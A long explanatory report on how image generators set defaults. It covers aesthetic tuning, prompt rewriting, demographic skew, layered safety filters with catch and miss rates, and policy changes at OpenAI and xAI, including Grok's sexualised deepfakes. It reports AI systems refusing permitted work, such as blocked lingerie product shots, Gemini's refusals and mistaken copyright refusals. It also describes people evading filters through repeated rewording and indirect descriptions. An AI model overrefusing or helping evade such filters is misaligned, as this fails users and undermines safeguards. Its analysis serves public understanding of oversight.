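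*Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model*, a summary of Krea's account, describes two stages. Pretraining covers as many styles and subjects as possible, including bad pictures, so that users can later tell the model what to avoid. Post-training then narrows the range to a single aesthetic, which required fewer than a million carefully chosen pictures. Krea found that mixing different people's tastes at this stage led back to symmetrical compositions and softened textures.

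Black Forest Labs says that people rated FLUX.1 Krea on a par with its closed model FLUX1.1 [pro], so a model tuned to a deliberate taste can evidently please a lot of people. Users still have no more say over the default, since somebody at Krea chose it. But they gain an alternative that is easy to adopt, because FLUX.1 Krea works with the tools people had already built for FLUX.1 [dev].

Another option is to model each user's taste instead of a shared one. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits a separate reward model to individual users' choices. Its real-user experiments use the 631 people with the most comparisons in Pick-a-Pic and hold back 50 comparisons from each to test the predictions. This works only for people who have already made many choices, so new users would still start with a default set by someone else.

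### When a user asks for an ugly picture

A shared taste does little harm if users can override it by asking for something else. In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether they can. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions from the COCO image collection so that each asked for two to four qualities that raters usually dislike, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or a gloomy mood. They then generated one picture from each original caption and one from each rewritten caption, using ten models.

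HPSv3 scores, which mostly fall between 0 and 15, measured how far each model departed from conventional beauty. A large drop in score from the ordinary picture to the deliberately unattractive one suggests that the model followed the prompt.

| Model | Further tuning | Change in HPSv3 score | Score of the "ugly" picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | None by the researchers cited below | −3.2 | 9.1 |
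| DanceFlux | General aesthetics and prompt matching | −1.1 | 12.8 |
| PrefFlux | Following complex prompts | −2.8 | 10.2 |
| Flux Krea | Krea's own taste | −4.4 | 7.7 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | None | −4.0 | 4.4 |
| Playground 2.5 | General aesthetics | −4.2 | 7.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | None | −5.2 | 6.5 |
| Same, GenEval version | Following prompts | −4.9 | 6.6 |
| Same, PickScore version | General aesthetics | −2.8 | 10.7 |
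| Nano Banana (closed) | Unpublished | −9.4 | 2.7 |

DanceFlux did worst. In about 64 percent of cases, the picture it meant to be ugly fit the request no better than its ordinary one. Flux Krea did best in its family, perhaps because Krea started from a version of Flux not yet tuned for aesthetics. The PickScore version's pictures stayed more polished than its base model's, but the share of cases where its ugly picture fit the request better than its ordinary one was not significantly lower.

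Guo and colleagues also gave reward models both pictures along with the unattractive prompt, to see which one scored higher. The correct answer came from a large vision-language model, whose judgements agreed closely with human ratings. BLIP, a network that only matches pictures to text, was right 96.5 percent of the time, and the similar CLIP 91.3 percent. The reward models did worse:

- PickScore: 85.1 percent
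- HPS: 83.5 percent
- ImageReward: 76.2 percent
- MPS: 70.6 percent
- HPSv2.1: 56.5 percent
- HPSv3: 38.1 percent

HPSv3 therefore usually preferred the prettier picture that ignored the request. The other reward models made this mistake less often, and PickScore performed about as well as GPT-5-Chat, so the finding applies to some reward models much more than to others.

Pictures of faces gave similar results. When the prompt described an angry person, HPSv3 picked the angry face over the happy one only 19 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for BLIP. DanceFlux generated happy faces on request but usually failed at angry, fearful and sad ones. Nano Banana generated all four.

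Guo and colleagues then tested images made by people. They collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain or harsh exposure, and generated a clean picture of each subject. Even when the prompt asked for these effects, HPSv3 scored the clean picture an average of 5.9 points higher than the photograph. About 10,000 paintings averaged 5.86, below most modern image generators, and Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23. BLIP matched the paintings to their captions well, so their content was recognisable.

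### Do developers' values override users'?

Guo and colleagues conclude that aesthetic tuning "prioritizes developer-centered values" over what users want. Their experiments support part of this. DanceFlux's polish persists even when the prompt explicitly asks for something else, so it is more than a default. The developers of such a model also made the choices that led to this, including which raters' preferences to use and how hard to optimise for them. For HPSv3, nearly 89 percent of annotators were between 18 and 40, and the agreement threshold removed the pairs that would have shown unusual tastes.

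But the taste came from raters, and Guo and colleagues elsewhere describe it as the average preference of an imaginary person. This means the majority's taste overrides that of individuals, which is a different complaint from a company imposing its own values. Guo and colleagues suggest that developers may also be protecting themselves from legal trouble or bad publicity, but they don't test for this motive in their experiments.

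The comparison between models weakens the charge. Google has a reputation to protect and full control of Nano Banana, yet that model followed prompts for unattractive images best. The clearest failure, DanceFlux, came from a research project on training methods. A reward model's low score affects users only if someone uses that reward model to train a generator or select images. None of the generators whose tuning Guo and colleagues describe used HPSv3, the worst-performing reward model, although DanceFlux used its predecessor, HPSv2.1.

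Guo and colleagues accept that a system may reasonably favour popular tastes when the prompt doesn't specify otherwise. They object when it still does so against an explicit instruction, and they note that Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image can produce both conventional beauty and its opposite. If so, developers can please the majority by default and still follow instructions that ask for something else. The failures look more like careless optimisation than a policy, though the user who asked for a bleak picture gets a cheerful one either way.

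### What prompt rewriting adds

Image models learn from long, detailed captions, but many users type only a few words. Lee and colleagues built Krea 2's prompt expander to supply the missing detail. They had a language model turn detailed captions into the short requests a user might have typed, then trained another to do the reverse. Given "a dog in a park", an expander like this might add that the dog is a wet terrier, the sun is low and the picture is on 35-millimetre film. The user requested none of these details, so each is a stylistic default.

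The expander has its own defaults. Lee and colleagues made it slightly favour photographic terms when a request seems to call for realism. They then used reinforcement learning to reward expansions that led to better pictures and kept to the user's request. Expanders trained this way can settle into one safe "house style", for the same reason that generators do. To prevent this, the team also rewarded variety among the pictures. When they reduced that reward too far, the pictures quickly became alike again.

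Prompt rewriting should be easier to inspect than preference tuning because its additions are readable text, but whether anyone can read them depends on who runs the system. When OpenAI introduced DALL·E 3 in 2023, it published instructions that told a language model to expand short prompts into detailed descriptions of 15 to 80 words. Its developer service returned the rewritten prompt with the picture but did not let developers turn rewriting off. People who run an open-weight model themselves can read and edit the rewriter's instructions, but a visitor to a hosted tool may not know that it rewrites prompts.

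### Defaults about people

OpenAI also used rewriting to change which people appeared. In the DALL·E 3 system card, it acknowledged that the model, by default, disproportionately showed people who looked white, female and young. When a prompt didn't specify what people looked like, ChatGPT could add a description before sending the prompt to the image model.

In February 2024, Google's Gemini responded to requests for German soldiers of the Second World War with pictures that included Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people about three weeks after launching the feature. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The system had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.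 Google brought back pictures of people that August, at first for paying subscribers.

Raghavan did not say whether the tuning was in the model's weights or in the prompt rewriting, and users could not check. They could work around a default by specifying what they wanted, but Gemini's mistake affected prompts that had already done so. The prompt "A German soldier in 1943" does not mention ethnicity, but anyone who knows the history can infer it from the nationality and date.

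Researchers usually measure a demographic default by running the same unspecific prompt many times and counting who appears. A count from a closed product reflects the whole system, including any prompt rewriter. A count from an open-weight model without a rewriter may not hold for a hosted version that has one, or for a community fine-tune with its own skew. Researchers also have to choose whether to compare the count with equal numbers, the actual make-up of a profession or the make-up of the training data, and each choice can lead to a different verdict on the same model.

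Western-looking faces remain a common default. Guo and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Vargas-Veleda and colleagues as evidence that image models frequently favour Western features and leave out people who don't fit dominant beauty standards. Guo and colleagues attribute demographic skews mainly to pretraining data and aesthetic skews to preference tuning.

That division is probably too simple. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* reports that widely used aesthetic scorers give higher marks to certain subjects, such as portraits of women, and to soft focus and bright light. A developer who carefully balances the training data may therefore reintroduce a demographic skew by later tuning the model towards pictures that score well.

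## Filters around a closed model

The developer of a closed image model can filter requests and finished pictures, so it doesn't have to rely only on what the model has learned. These filters run on the developer's computers, so users cannot remove them, and the developer can adjust them without retraining the model. OpenAI outlines its filters in system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models.

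### One request through ChatGPT

In the system OpenAI describes for Images 2.5, a language model first compares a user's request with the company's policies. For example, a user might upload a photograph of a colleague and ask ChatGPT to show him in handcuffs. If the language model finds a violation, ChatGPT refuses and the image model never receives the request.

A request that passes goes to the image system along with the photograph. A monitor, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, checks both before generation begins. The system also analyses the photograph and text together, because a harmless photograph and a harmless-looking sentence can amount to a malicious edit. The image model then generates the picture, and the monitor checks it before the user sees it. A violation at any stage means the user gets no picture. Pictures that pass carry metadata about their origin and an invisible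 watermark.

The early checks save OpenAI the cost of generating images it would throw away. The final check catches forbidden images that come from innocent-looking prompts.

The monitor also checks for dangerous biological content. Before releasing Images 2.0, OpenAI tried to get the model to draw infographics that would help a novice make dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert judged a few of them accurate enough to be possibly useful, according to OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for that version. OpenAI now applies a biological safety policy to every input and output. Automated systems and human reviewers then look for patterns of misuse, and the company suspends some of the accounts involved.

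### What changed during 2026

OpenAI published cards for three versions of its image generator in 2026. In the April card, for Images 2.0, the first check consisted of text classifiers, which sort requests into categories learned from labelled examples. By September, when Images 2.5 came out, language models had replaced these classifiers. The September card also adds a step that analyses text and photograph together, and describes the monitor as trained to consider the intent behind a prompt.

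A language model can apply a written policy to a case that nobody has labelled. But OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, which covers a separate moderation model of this kind, reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still be more accurate, and that reasoning takes more time and computing power.

Images 2.6 followed on November 4. It generates pictures 50 percent faster and can make short animations, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). The company's safety hub, *Deployment safety*, lists a card covering the version's evaluations and safeguards. The test results below are for the two earlier versions and may not hold for 2.6.

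Animation and speed both make filtering harder, as the video company Runway found when it prepared to stream AI video live. Runway normally checks a finished video before showing it, but viewers of a live stream see the video as the model makes it. *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) explains that Runway therefore sends frames to a fast filter during the stream and stops the stream if the filter finds a problem. A check takes less than half a second on average, but in testing, borderline requests sometimes produced glimpses of nudity before the stream stopped. Runway checks the whole video again before anyone can download it, because frames that look fine individually can together show something forbidden.

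Runway's fast filter is a LoRA on Gemma, an open-weight language model from Google. A company can thus keep its video model closed while using an open-weight model to moderate it.

### How much each layer catches

For the April card, OpenAI ran 3,112 prompts that it had written to provoke violations. A grader judged each picture ten times, and the consensus was that 685 of them, or 22 percent, broke OpenAI's policy. The company then worked out which of those 685 each layer would have stopped:

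- Both the prompt check and the image check caught 469.
- Only the image check caught 129.
- Only the prompt check caught 60.
- Neither caught 27.

The image check was stronger, but dropping the prompt check would have more than tripled the misses, from 27 to 87. If the two checks had failed independently, about 20 pictures would have passed both. The actual number, 27, is not much higher, so the checks mostly have different weaknesses.

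Images 2.0 also has a thinking mode, in which the model reasons and can search the web before drawing. OpenAI trained it to turn forbidden requests into acceptable ones. In this mode, 6.7 percent of its pictures broke the policy, compared with 22 percent in the standard mode. However, the filters caught a smaller share of those violations, 87.5 percent instead of 96.1, perhaps because the training had already dealt with the obvious cases. These two effects nearly cancelled out, and about 99 percent of the test prompts ended without a forbidden picture in either mode.

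### Results for Images 2.5

The September card covers two models, Sunburst and Flare, and uses Images 2.0 as the baseline. OpenAI again wrote prompts to provoke violations and sorted the results into three groups: the model drew an acceptable picture, the filters blocked a forbidden one, or a forbidden one got through. The table gives results for all three groups for Sunburst, but only for the third group for Flare and Images 2.0.

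| Type of prompt | Sunburst: acceptable picture | Sunburst: blocked | Sunburst: got through | Flare: got through | Images 2.0: got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
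| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Other wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% |
| Everything else, such as religious figures | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |

Sexual and political prompts had similarly low failure rates for different reasons. Blocking prevented almost all the failures on sexual prompts. For political prompts, the model usually drew something that OpenAI's policy allows, though possibly tamer than what the user asked for. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, but a request for a misleading picture of a politician has many more acceptable versions than a request for explicit sex. The card doesn't measure how closely the acceptable pictures matched the prompts.

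The filters around Sunburst blocked 99 percent of the forbidden pictures from sexual prompts but only 78 percent of those from prompts about "other wrongdoing", which covers violent and nonviolent offences. A filter can recognise a naked body from the picture alone, but whether a picture would help someone commit a crime depends on context.

XSafe AI's *A Safety Report* (2026) found a similar pattern in an outside test of two image models. Both reliably suppressed nudity but tended to miss copyright infringement and political content that broke regulations. The XSafe team attributes these failures to the models' difficulty inferring a request's legal context from visual patterns.

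The improvement over Images 2.0 is less certain than it appears in the table. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the versions in the share of forbidden pictures that got through, either overall or in any category. The significant changes were that both new models drew more acceptable pictures and needed less blocking.

Some categories are also tiny. OpenAI doesn't give their sizes, but the smallest set that fits the extremism percentages has 39 prompts. If the set is that size, the drop from 2.56 percent to zero represents a single picture. The results for sexual content would fit a set of 193 prompts, with one failure for Sunburst, two for Flare and four for Images 2.0.

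In April, 27 of 3,112 pictures from Images 2.0 (0.9 percent) got past the filters. In September, OpenAI put the figure for Images 2.0 at 1.64 percent. The increase from one card to the next doesn't establish a trend, because the prompts may have been harder in September, or the grading or filter settings may have been different.

### Why these are not everyday rates

OpenAI warns that the test does not reflect ordinary traffic. Most people who ask ChatGPT for a birthday card or a logo are not trying to get around the filters, so the share of all pictures that break the policy should be far below 1 percent.

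However, the test may understate a determined user's chance of getting a forbidden picture. It uses a fixed list of prompts, while a person can reword a request after each refusal. If each attempt had an independent 1.09 percent chance of success, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 42 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9891⁵⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI may suspend the account first, so this calculation only illustrates how quickly small chances add up.

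Outside researchers have also bypassed the filters. In June 2026, the BBC reported that the security company Mindgard had got ChatGPT to produce sexualised and violent images of AI-generated adults, according to Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*. OpenAI added safeguards in response and was still adding more when the report appeared.

Reports like this and the companies' own failure counts are a poor basis for ranking products. Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* points out that a company may find more harmful outputs simply because it has tested more widely or become better at detecting them.

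### What small error rates mean at 4 billion pictures a week

OpenAI says people now create 4 billion images a week with its tools. The example below uses that figure and two invented rates. It assumes that one request in 10,000 is for a forbidden picture and that the filters wrongly block one harmless request in 1,000. It also assumes that Sunburst's test results apply to real attempts.

| Quantity | Calculation | Per week |
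|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests | 4 billion × 0.0001 | 400,000 |
| Forbidden pictures that get through | 400,000 × 0.0109 | 4,360 |
| Forbidden pictures blocked | 400,000 × 0.219 | 87,600 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 3,999,600,000 × 0.001 | About 4 million |

On these assumptions, the filters block about 900 harmless requests for every forbidden picture they miss, and roughly 98 of every 100 blocks are mistakes. Harmless requests so outnumber forbidden ones that even a tiny error rate produces many mistaken blocks. If forbidden requests were ten times as common and mistaken blocks one-tenth as common, the filters would miss 43,600 forbidden pictures and block about 400,000 harmless requests.

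A developer can be much less careful with a filter on training data than with one on generated pictures, because no user is waiting for the training pictures it discards. OpenAI's filter removed roughly 5 percent of DALL·E 2's training data. Blocking the same share of generated pictures at today's volume would mean 200 million refusals a week.

### Harmless requests that the filters block

Neither the April card nor the September card says how often OpenAI blocks harmless requests. OpenAI's scoring would not reveal the rate either, because it counts a test as a success whenever no forbidden picture reaches the user, so a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score. In the April test, the grader judged 2,427 pictures harmless. It would have been useful for OpenAI to publish how many of those the filters would have blocked, though prompts written to provoke violations would probably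 give a higher rate than everyday ones.

The remaining evidence is mostly complaints. In *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, a post on Google's developer forum, someone who works in the lingerie and sleepwear trade describes using Google's image model to replace costly photo shoots. The poster says that after several months the model began to reject these requests consistently, including requests for ordinary product pictures of people wearing lingerie. One complaint can't establish how common the problem is or whether Google changed its filter, but it illustrates the risk a business takes when it relies on a content default that another company controls.

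Such errors are predictable with lingerie, medical illustration and life drawing, because these images are hard for a nudity filter to classify. Most of the burden of a cautious filter falls on people with legitimate work in these fields, while someone who wants a logo may never notice it.

Companies that build on OpenAI's models have more room to tighten the filters than to loosen them. The image service's most lenient moderation setting is "low". For stricter filtering, companies can add a free moderation model, which scores a text or picture for each category of harmful content, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). They can then block anything that scores above a threshold they choose.

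Developers also have a reason to filter strictly, because they could lose access to the models if they block too little, whereas blocking too much only annoys some customers. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* urges developers to plan for misuse from the earliest stage, and its *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* warns that the company bans developers who fail to fix a persistent pattern of abuse on their apps.

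### What a refused user learns

A refusal often comes with a reason, but the reason may not help the user. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini Removed a Hijab From an AI-Generated Image* (2026) recounts that when Gemini refused to remove the hijab in the Guardian's test, it gave a reason that applied to photos of real people, although the woman was AI-generated. Gemini had either misclassified the picture as a photo of a real person or applied a rule for real people to every realistic face. The user can't tell which, so they don't know whether a different picture would have worked. Google, OpenAI and xAI, whose chatbot Grok also removed the hijab, declined to comment to the Guardian.

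OpenAI has replaced ChatGPT's ordinary refusal of attempts to find child sexual abuse material with a warning that interrupts the user, explains the consequences and points to sources of help. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI also deletes the conversation and pauses the person's access to ChatGPT for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities. A false alarm is therefore far more serious than the loss of a picture, so accurate detection matters most here.

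### OpenAI's classifier for child abuse images

OpenAI announced those warnings and a new classifier for CSAM on November 16, 2026, in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. Companies have long searched for this material by hash matching, which compares a picture's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. A classifier can also flag new pictures, which hash matching can't find and AI generators can make without limit. OpenAI's classifier also estimates whether a picture is AI-generated, which the company describes as a first for a widely available tool.

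OpenAI developed the classifier with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American nonprofit that receives reports of such material. After testing it on images uploaded by users, OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48 percent fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. A flagged image would therefore be about 1.9 times (1 / 0.52) as likely to contain abuse as before, which OpenAI describes as about twice as likely.

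Early users of the classifier measured different things, so their results are hard to compare. At fal, a company that hosts image models, reviewers confirmed 72 percent of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. SafetyKit measured recall and found that the classifier detected 90 percent of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

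Precision also depends on how common the material is. Suppose a classifier catches 90 percent of abuse images and wrongly flags one harmless image in 10,000. On a test set in which half the images show abuse, more than 99.9 percent of its flags are correct. On a service where one upload in a million shows abuse, fewer than 1 percent are. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), the model card that OpenAI (2026) published with the classifier explains why precision can differ greatly between a prepared test set and real traffic.

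The card also breaks down the results by age, race and sex. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that the main signal caught 61.3 percent of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other racial groups. If the test set resembles real material, the classifier has a similar gap in actual use. It also performs worse on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not tested it on video.

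Rodriguez and colleagues nevertheless praise OpenAI for publishing these figures, since no other maker of a CSAM classifier has released a model card, and the other makers' tools may have the same gaps or worse. Camille François, a co-author, works at ROOST, which makes free safety software and helped OpenAI distribute the classifier. That connection gives some reason to discount the praise, but OpenAI measured the disparity itself and had little incentive to exaggerate it.

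OpenAI offers the classifier free, but only to organisations it has approved. According to ROOST, applicants must have a way to review flagged pictures and report them to NCMEC. ROOST's own program, Coop, provides both at no cost, so a small company that hosts an image generator could meet the requirement without building a review system, though it would still need people to look at what the classifier flags. An individual running an open-weight model at home would be unlikely to qualify and would not be required to apply.

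## How companies write and change the rules for closed models

The filters around a closed model enforce rules that people at the company wrote. Few users read those rules, but when the company changes one, the default changes for everyone who uses the service.

### From a written rule to a default

Companies tend to write one set of rules for users and another for the model. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) lists what people may not do with Google's models, while Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* describes what Gemini should avoid producing. OpenAI has usage policies for its customers and a separate Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour.

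These documents block images only after someone turns them into instructions, training data or filters. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes an example from the image generator that OpenAI built into ChatGPT in March 2025. At launch, OpenAI did not allow users to edit uploaded photographs of children. To apply the rule, it built a classifier that labels each upload as showing a photorealistic child, a photorealistic adult or neither, and tuned it to choose "child" in uncertain cases. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier recognised 97 percent of the children, but about a fifth of the images it labelled as children showed something else, so the default also covered some adults who look young.

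OpenAI applies other rules through training, for example by teaching the chat model to refuse forbidden requests. On prompts from outside testers, letting the chat model refuse raised the share of cases that produced no forbidden picture from 95.5 to 97.1 percent, but lowered the share of permitted requests that went through from 94.1 to 85.6 percent. Someone at the company has to decide whether the gain is worth the loss, because no measurement can settle that.

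After releasing a model, the company learns from complaints and news reports where a rule or its enforcement has gone wrong, and it may revise either one. How quickly it does so seems to depend a good deal on who complains.

### OpenAI's change of March 2025

OpenAI had tried to stop its DALL·E models from depicting any public figure, but it dropped that rule and loosened several others with its new image generator. Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behaviour, explained the decisions on her blog. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025) describes a shift from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a narrower effort to prevent real-world harm.

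Under the new rules, ChatGPT could draw adult public figures unless they opted out. Jang says OpenAI did not want to judge who was important enough to deserve protection, so it offered the opt-out to anyone its models could depict. OpenAI also stopped treating some physical traits as forbidden subjects. The previous model had refused requests such as "make this person heavier" or "make this person's eyes look more Asian", and Jang thought these refusals implied there was something offensive about being heavy or looking Asian.

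OpenAI had similar doubts about banning swastikas and other hateful symbols outright, because they also appear in history lessons and some cultural traditions. Its written rule allowed them in critical, educational or neutral contexts, as long as the image did not clearly praise an extremist cause. It kept stricter limits for anyone under 18.

Jang's main reason was that the staff of an AI company should not decide what other people may create. She also argued that harm is easy to overrate, because a company can always imagine someone using a meme to hurt people. If it allows small pleasures only when they outweigh the worst case, it will refuse far too much, and no one will notice the good uses that its refusals prevent.

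She also gave the more practical reason that OpenAI's technical controls had become more precise. If a company can't tell a history lesson from propaganda, it has to allow both or ban both. The case for the new rules therefore depends heavily on how well the filters judge context, and OpenAI admitted in the addendum that they sometimes can't judge it. For example, a user might bully someone with a picture whose meaning only the victim would recognise. OpenAI decided to allow more of these borderline pictures and rely on people to report abuse.

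No particular scandal preceded the change. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* suggests it may have been a response to competition from xAI, whose Grok 3 placed almost no restrictions on images, and to political demands in the United States for AI to be "less woke". Jang mentions neither. The timing fits both her explanation and The Decoder's, and both could be true.

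### Objections to the new rules

The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the change. In a note on *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Willison (2025) recalls that when OpenAI had the only models worth using, it felt as if San Francisco's values were being pushed on the whole world. He credits the growing number of developers elsewhere, more than OpenAI, with ending this. That seems right, since a San Francisco company still chose the looser default.

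Critics focused on public figures. BGR objected that ChatGPT could now produce fake photographs indistinguishable from real ones, and asked where the opt-out list was and why OpenAI had not announced it before the launch. The University of Technology Sydney (2025) observed that pictures of public figures were already spreading widely online, and that politicians had either decided against opting out or did not know they could. OpenAI claimed at the time that ChatGPT had gained a million users in an hour, so many people could already use the tool before someone who heard about the opt-out a week later could respond.

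The complaint about timing is the stronger one. An opt-out puts the work on the person depicted, who has to learn that it exists and then opt out again with every other company that offers one. It also does little for people who aren't famous, because the model can't draw them from a name alone but can edit a photograph of them. By July 2025, OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) required users to get explicit consent from any real person whose picture they edited. But ChatGPT can't check with the person in the photograph, so in practice the default depended on what the filters blocked.

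OpenAI soon had to abandon its policy of letting Sora 2, its video generator, use copyrighted characters unless rights holders opted out. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a move towards opt-in, Gizmodo reported. Users had also been making videos of dead celebrities, including Robin Williams and Fred Rogers, and Martin Luther King Jr.'s daughter publicly asked people to stop making them of her father. MPR News (2025) reported that OpenAI issued new policies in response to concerns from Hollywood studios, unions and talent agencies. Unlike the average person whose photograph is edited, these groups had lawyers and contracts they could offer or withhold.

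### Artists' styles and people's looks

OpenAI was more cautious about artists. In March 2025 it added a refusal for requests for a living artist's style, but it allowed the styles of studios. Users quickly made huge numbers of pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT sometimes refused these requests too, citing copyright, although OpenAI had apparently meant to allow them. Users who were refused would naturally have assumed that this was company policy.

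The addendum also includes a policy on stylistic defaults. When a prompt doesn't specify what a person looks like, OpenAI wants the model to show a range that suits the context instead of always showing the most common type. The new model came somewhat closer to this than DALL·E 3 had. For prompts about a single person, such as "a doctor", the share of men fell from 86 to 79 percent, and the share of people a classifier labelled white fell from 90 to 67 percent. OpenAI also tested prompts about people whose appearance is historically known, such as "the founding fathers", to avoid the kind of mistake Gemini had made with German soldiers. The pictures matched expectations 97 percent of the time, up from 92 percent.

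### What OpenAI's policy provides now

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, contain little of the detail in Jang's post. They don't mention hateful symbols, physical traits or the opt-out for public figures. They forbid using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", which leaves room for an obvious caricature but not a convincing fake photograph. They also forbid non-consensual intimate content, political campaigning, election interference and attempts to infringe intellectual property. Customers can appeal if they think OpenAI has enforced a rule wrongly.

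The filters cover more than these policies do. In its September 2026 card for Images 2.5, OpenAI lists religious satire among the things its safeguards should protect against, but the usage policies don't mention it, so a cartoonist who had read them might not expect a refusal.

Sexual content is similarly unclear. The usage policies contain no general ban on erotic pictures of imaginary adults, and Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI would allow erotica for adult users. Yet the image filters treat sexual content as a violation. *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, a post on OpenAI's forum, complains that ChatGPT ruled out explicit content permanently despite Altman's promise. ChatGPT is not a reliable source on its own future rules, but the confusion is understandable.

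OpenAI has kept to Jang's general idea more than to the details. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) says the company used to check images against a list of forbidden categories and now gives more weight to whether they would cause real harm.

### Grok before January 2026

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, started from a more permissive position. It launched its Grok Imagine generator in 2025 with a "Spicy" mode for adult themes. Its acceptable use policy prohibited showing real people "in a pornographic manner", but Mashable (2025) found that the generator would readily make sexually suggestive pictures and videos, stopping short of nudity, kissing and sexual acts. Mashable thought xAI had calibrated it to exploit the gap between "sexual" and "pornographic". Whether or not xAI intended this, its written rule did not clearly forbid putting a real woman in a bikini.

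The gap became much more important in late December, when X, xAI's social network, let users edit photographs by asking Grok's account in a public post. People began replying to women's photographs by telling Grok to undress the women, and Grok posted the results publicly. Bloomberg's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported on January 2 that some of the pictures showed minors in minimal clothing. These pictures broke xAI's existing ban on sexualising children, so xAI had failed to enforce its policy as well as to draft it properly.

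The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images between December 29 and January 8, including about 23,000 of children, according to Truthdig's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI*. That would average about 11,000 an hour. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, put the number showing women at 1.8 million or more, based on separate estimates by The New York Times and the campaign group. The estimates cover different things and neither is exact, but both imply that Grok ordinarily made such images, not just for a few people who had found a trick.

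### The restrictions and what they left out

X first restricted image editing to paying users on January 9, when it already faced public anger, government investigations and criticism from children's organisations. Fewer people could then edit images, but Grok would still make the same edits for those who paid. Futurism pointed out that subscribers could still have Grok undress people, and that the Grok website still made extremely graphic images for free. Malaysia and Indonesia imposed bans two days after the restriction.

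On January 14, X changed the permission default. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) quotes its announcement that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis", even for subscribers. SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026) links the decision to worldwide criticism and an investigation by California's attorney general. X faced so many pressures in the same two weeks that nobody outside the company can say which was decisive.

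*Undressed Images Spur Regulators* explains that the ban on editing applied everywhere, but X would stop Grok from generating new pictures of real people in revealing clothing only where such pictures were illegal. The announcement also covered only Grok's account on the social network, and people could still use Grok elsewhere.

The ban did not cover imaginary adults. Musk said that Grok should allow upper-body nudity for them when users had turned on adult content, as in an R-rated film, according to The Tatva. The distinction is coherent, since an invented person can't be a victim of non-consensual imagery. But it is harder to enforce than a ban on all nudity, because the filter has to detect whether a realistic face belongs to a real person.

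### What reporters found in April and June

NBC reported in April that sexualised deepfakes were still a problem. X's safety team replied that X prohibited users from generating explicit deepfakes without consent and from using its tools to undress real people, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. The team was restating the rule, but NBC had questioned its enforcement.

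In June, reporters went through hundreds of public links on the Grok website. WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) describes pictures and videos of celebrities and at least one politician, some showing full nudity or sex acts and others showing a giant man holding the woman captive. IBTimes UK, summarising the investigation, reported dozens of highly sexualised items. That count is a poor guide to how often Grok makes them, because Grok keeps users' creations private by default. Some users had got past the filters by describing what they wanted indirectly, without explicit words.

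WIRED also gave similar prompts to other companies' assistants. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude blocked them, while Gemini refused one and fulfilled another, producing an image of a celebrity trapped in a giant's hand. Filters are best at detecting nudity, which a captivity scene need not include.

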